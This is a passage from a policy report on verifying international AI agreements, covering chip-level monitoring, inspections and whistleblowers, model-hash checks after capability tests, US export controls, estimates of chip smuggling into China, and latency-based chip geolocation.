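The weakness is having to trust the company that made the chip and manages its secret keys. Chinese officials might not trust a statement signed by an American chip, since the US government might be able to influence the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current versions offer limited protection against people who can physically attack the chip. These versions are also typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale.

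States could instead attach a separate security processor to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The MIRI survey estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A device that can block forbidden work could also give whoever controls it power over another country's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

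### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal secret projects that no sensor is positioned to detect. Without new technology, inspectors could interview engineers about their work and compare their answers, and a treaty could protect and reward staff who report violations confidentially.

Someone is more likely to report a large secret project than a small one. If each person on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. The real chances might be lower because a government would pick people it considered loyal. Baker and colleagues therefore rate the effectiveness of these methods as unclear. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

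### How soon the methods could work

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence work. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, only 1.6% of violations would get past all six. In practice some failures would coincide, for example if a government kept inspectors out of a site. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

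Harack and colleagues reached a somewhat more hopeful conclusion in 2025, even though they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

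Researchers found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Some are already verifiable, such as those under which states pool their resources for a common project. States could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they built special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides had inspected. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons would remain very hard to verify. They also found that early research and policy work would make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security.

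The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic than Harack and colleagues. It lists the amount of compute, its location and how much of it goes to training among the things that people could verify then or soon after. The two assessments differ partly because measuring how much compute a cooperative operator has is much easier than proving that a hostile state is not misusing its own.

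Cankaya's design goals are for a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years, but that includes developing the technology, so the two timescales conflict less than they appear to. The disagreement is clearer over whether rivals could ever trust the same hardware. Cankaya advises researchers to stop giving priority to chips that both sides trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build shared electronic systems and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

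Two small companies are trying to turn the designs into working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. Amodo also assessed the field's progress and found, according to a summary in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, that methods for re-running work have advanced, but the security of the computers that do it and the physical protection of sites are behind schedule.

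Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's security team will try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Lucid has given itself 18 months, and one of its targets is to estimate compute from power readings to within 10%. In the accounting example, a 10% error would be 900,000 chip-days, enough for about 30 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Lucid acknowledges that its system would not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips.

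A country can protect its own models sooner than it can reassure a rival. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers can already build data centres that protect AI models from advanced foreign spies. A foreign government would still need some way to find out what happens inside such a data centre.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An agreement that took effect in 2027 would probably have to rely on chip counts, inspectors, interviews and intelligence gathering. These methods could support a limit on how many chips a country has, but would be much less reliable for enforcing a limit on how they are used.

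Officials would also have to decide how to interpret a failed check, which could result from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. If a government can always blame a malfunction, the system will not deter it from cheating, but treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance how far an investigation may go.

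### From compute to dangerous capabilities

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show whether a model is dangerous. Two companies could each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, one on general text and the other with a large collection of biology data added. The power readings and chip counts could be identical, but only the second model might be able to help someone make a pathogen. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Baker and colleagues warn that confirming compliance with a technical limit does not show that the limit is set at the right level.

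A capability evaluation could fill this gap if inspectors could prove that the model they tested is the one the company uses. In the simplest method, inspectors would record a hash of the weights during the test, and the chips that serve customers could later report the hash of the model they have loaded. Alternatively, inspectors could take a random sample of answers that customers received, send the same requests to the tested model and check that its answers match. If a company used a different model for 5% of requests, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it.

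The AViD account describes such proof as technically feasible with current methods and useful to companies, which want to know if an employee or a hacker has altered a model. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build this part of the system before any treaty requires it. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties a model's answers to a specific set of weights.

A government could also run a confidential test on a company's model in a secure environment, without seeing the weights or showing the company its questions. That would reduce the problem of sharing tests for biological weapons, although both sides would have to trust the environment.

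A matching hash proves only that the weights are the same, so Cankaya would make developers register a model's tools and instructions along with each version. Developers also update their models often, and even a tiny change produces a new hash. Negotiators would have to decide which changes require a new test, since repeating every test after each small update could be very expensive.

Tests will improve, so a model that passed an early one might fail a later one. If developers kept the registered versions, inspectors could test them again. This would help correct old mistakes, but developers would have to store their most valuable secrets for years in a form that a rival's inspectors could ask to examine.

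## Export controls as a field test of chip tracking

The United States uses export controls to try to restrict which countries get advanced AI chips and who uses them. These controls are the largest working attempt to govern compute across borders, and they have tested chip tracking against people with a strong motive to defeat it. The evidence is observational, because there is no record of what would have happened without the controls. The United States imposed them on China without its agreement, and selling the restricted chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

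### From performance limits to rented computing

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chip exports based on how fast the chips do arithmetic and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, these chips were roughly as fast at arithmetic as the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Commerce restricted them too, so Nvidia designed the H20, which needed a licence from April 2025. AI developers could respond to a threshold on training compute in the same way, by training models just below it.

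An exporter needs a licence to send restricted chips to China, or to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese. Exporters therefore have to investigate who owns their customers and where the chips will go. Until recently, however, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips from a data centre abroad.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it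 processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers,

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% efficiency, 750 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, but would need more than ten years for 10^26. The rule makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier model, but still allows runs large enough that MIRI's treaty would ban them. The threshold also applies to linked data centres as a group, which covers customers who try to combine chips from several sites.

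The rule makes several other changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.
- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
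- Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

One remaining gap is that suppliers can sell chips without a licence to Chinese firms located in the United States (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

### Why 600,000 chips stopped in Hong Kong

The buyer's government can also block a sale, as shown by the case of the H200, a more capable version of the H100. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing H200 exports to China case by case, and it has approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A senior Commerce Department official pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

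Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, but did not say why or for how long (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

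### How many chips smugglers have moved

Three research groups have estimated how many chips reached China illegally. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number if the group's assumptions are right.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
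| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch looked at both ends of the smuggling route. On the export side, it collected cases from indictments and news reports, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The second involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites.

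Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. If, for illustration, 150,000 of the chips in known cases really reached China, the total would be

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 188,000 if investigators find 80% of smuggling

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 if they find 25%

150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 million if they find 10%

Epoch based its central estimate of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

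At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. CNAS (2025) had used similar evidence. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were probably unreliable. The three estimates in the table overlap, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

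Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the gap could come from differences in how customs offices record goods that pass through a third country. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its total was almost certainly too low.

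Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 chips were smuggled into China, making up about a third of the country's AI compute but only 3% of the world's. Together in one data centre, these chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four or five days, but they are probably spread among many owners. The controls may still have slowed China considerably, since it might have bought far more chips without them, but smuggling estimates don't measure how many more.

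### What Nvidia and the Justice Department say

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement, he said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also denied having believed that Megaspeed was doing so, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

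McGuire, who favours strict controls, considers the answers evasive because Huang would not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. In November 2023, soon after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide, a new Singaporean firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although Megaspeed had no customers and very little money. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

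Those 19 months are a reason to doubt end-user checks, which rely on companies to question customers who are about to pay them billions of dollars. Inspectors who took that long to become suspicious would be far too late for a pause like the one in Gan's model.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang, and that Nvidia was helping with investigations of other companies (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). But the department had not formally investigated Huang before late November and was relying on inquiries into Nvidia's customers, according to Reuters (*US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026). Blanche has also left open the possibility of charges if new evidence appears (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*, 2026). By his count, the department has charged 17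 people over alleged export violations in the past 18 months (Faisal, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*, 2026).

### Locating a chip by its reply time

If chips could prove where they are, officials would not have to wait for a seller to become suspicious. A trusted server could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres in both directions, so

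maximum distance = 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A server in Hanoi would be less useful because much of southern China is within 1,000 kilometres of it.

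A smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster, but could try to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near the server. A slow reply might mean that the chip is in Shenzhen, or that it is in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. If a chip stops replying, officials have to work out whether someone has moved it, unplugged it or broken it. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent it remotely without changing the result.

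The Chip Security Act would make exporters use some method of detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows location signals or other methods, such as periodic audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an audit they knew was coming. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. The requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would probably not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

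The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia reportedly told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, in private that it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The House's bill included the Chip Security Act (AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026)), but Congress had not yet passed it.

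Nvidia has already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang describes in his statement as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. He does not explain there how the software works or say how many customers use it.

Chinese officials have treated chip tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door", and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A device that reports to an American company would be hard to reuse in an international agreement, even if it only measured distance.

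### Would an agreement leak less?

Smuggling under export controls is a poor guide to smuggling under an agreement, because the people hiding chips and their reasons for doing so would change:

| | Export controls | An agreement with declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who hides chips | Brokers and companies seeking profit | Companies, or the state itself |
| Role of the Chinese government | No duty to help the United States | A duty to declare chips and investigate gaps |
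| Records inside China | Mostly closed to American investigators | Open to agreed inspections |
| Legal way to get computing | Restricted | Permitted chips at monitored sites |

Most of these changes should reduce leakage. Chinese police could raid brokers whom American investigators cannot reach, and companies would have less reason to buy smuggled chips if they could get legal ones. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it could organise a larger and better-hidden operation than any broker could. American officials could also hide chips, and they would start with far more of them.

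Past smuggling would also complicate the first declaration. If China honestly declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, American officials could not rule out another 500,000, since Epoch's range includes both 500,000 and 1 million. Plan A assumes that investigators would fail to find 1.5% of the world's chips. Smuggled chips alone came to about 3% at the end of 2025, so investigators would have had to find at least half of them to meet that assumption, even if they missed no other chips. Promising not to punish companies for smuggled chips they declare would probably help.

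### Bargaining power or lost trust

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls give China a reason to negotiate. The United States could offer chips in return for limits on AI, and cut off the supply if China cheated. A shortage of compute also makes a sudden breakout harder. In Gan's model, a follower with less compute than the leader takes much longer to catch up, so controls that preserve the difference could make a pause last longer.

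Critics can reply that the same advantage makes an agreement look like a trap. Salib warns that Beijing will reject permanent second place, and a pause would lock in a gap that the controls helped create. The United States also loosened its rules in January and tightened them in November, so Chinese leaders might doubt that a promised supply of chips would survive a change of policy in Washington. They have a good reason to build their own chips, and an American offer becomes less valuable to them as their own supply grows.

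The H200s in Hong Kong support the critics' case, since Beijing held back chips that the United States was willing to sell. But Chinese companies evidently still want them, so the offer still has some value. The September talks on AI did not cover chip controls, so American negotiators have not yet tested whether China would accept limits in exchange for chips.

Congress could make that test harder to run. The AI Overwatch Act, which is also in the defence bill, would write restrictions on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, according to McGuire. It would reassure people who fear a president will allow these sales without getting enough in return, but it would also stop a president from offering the chips in exchange for limits on AI.
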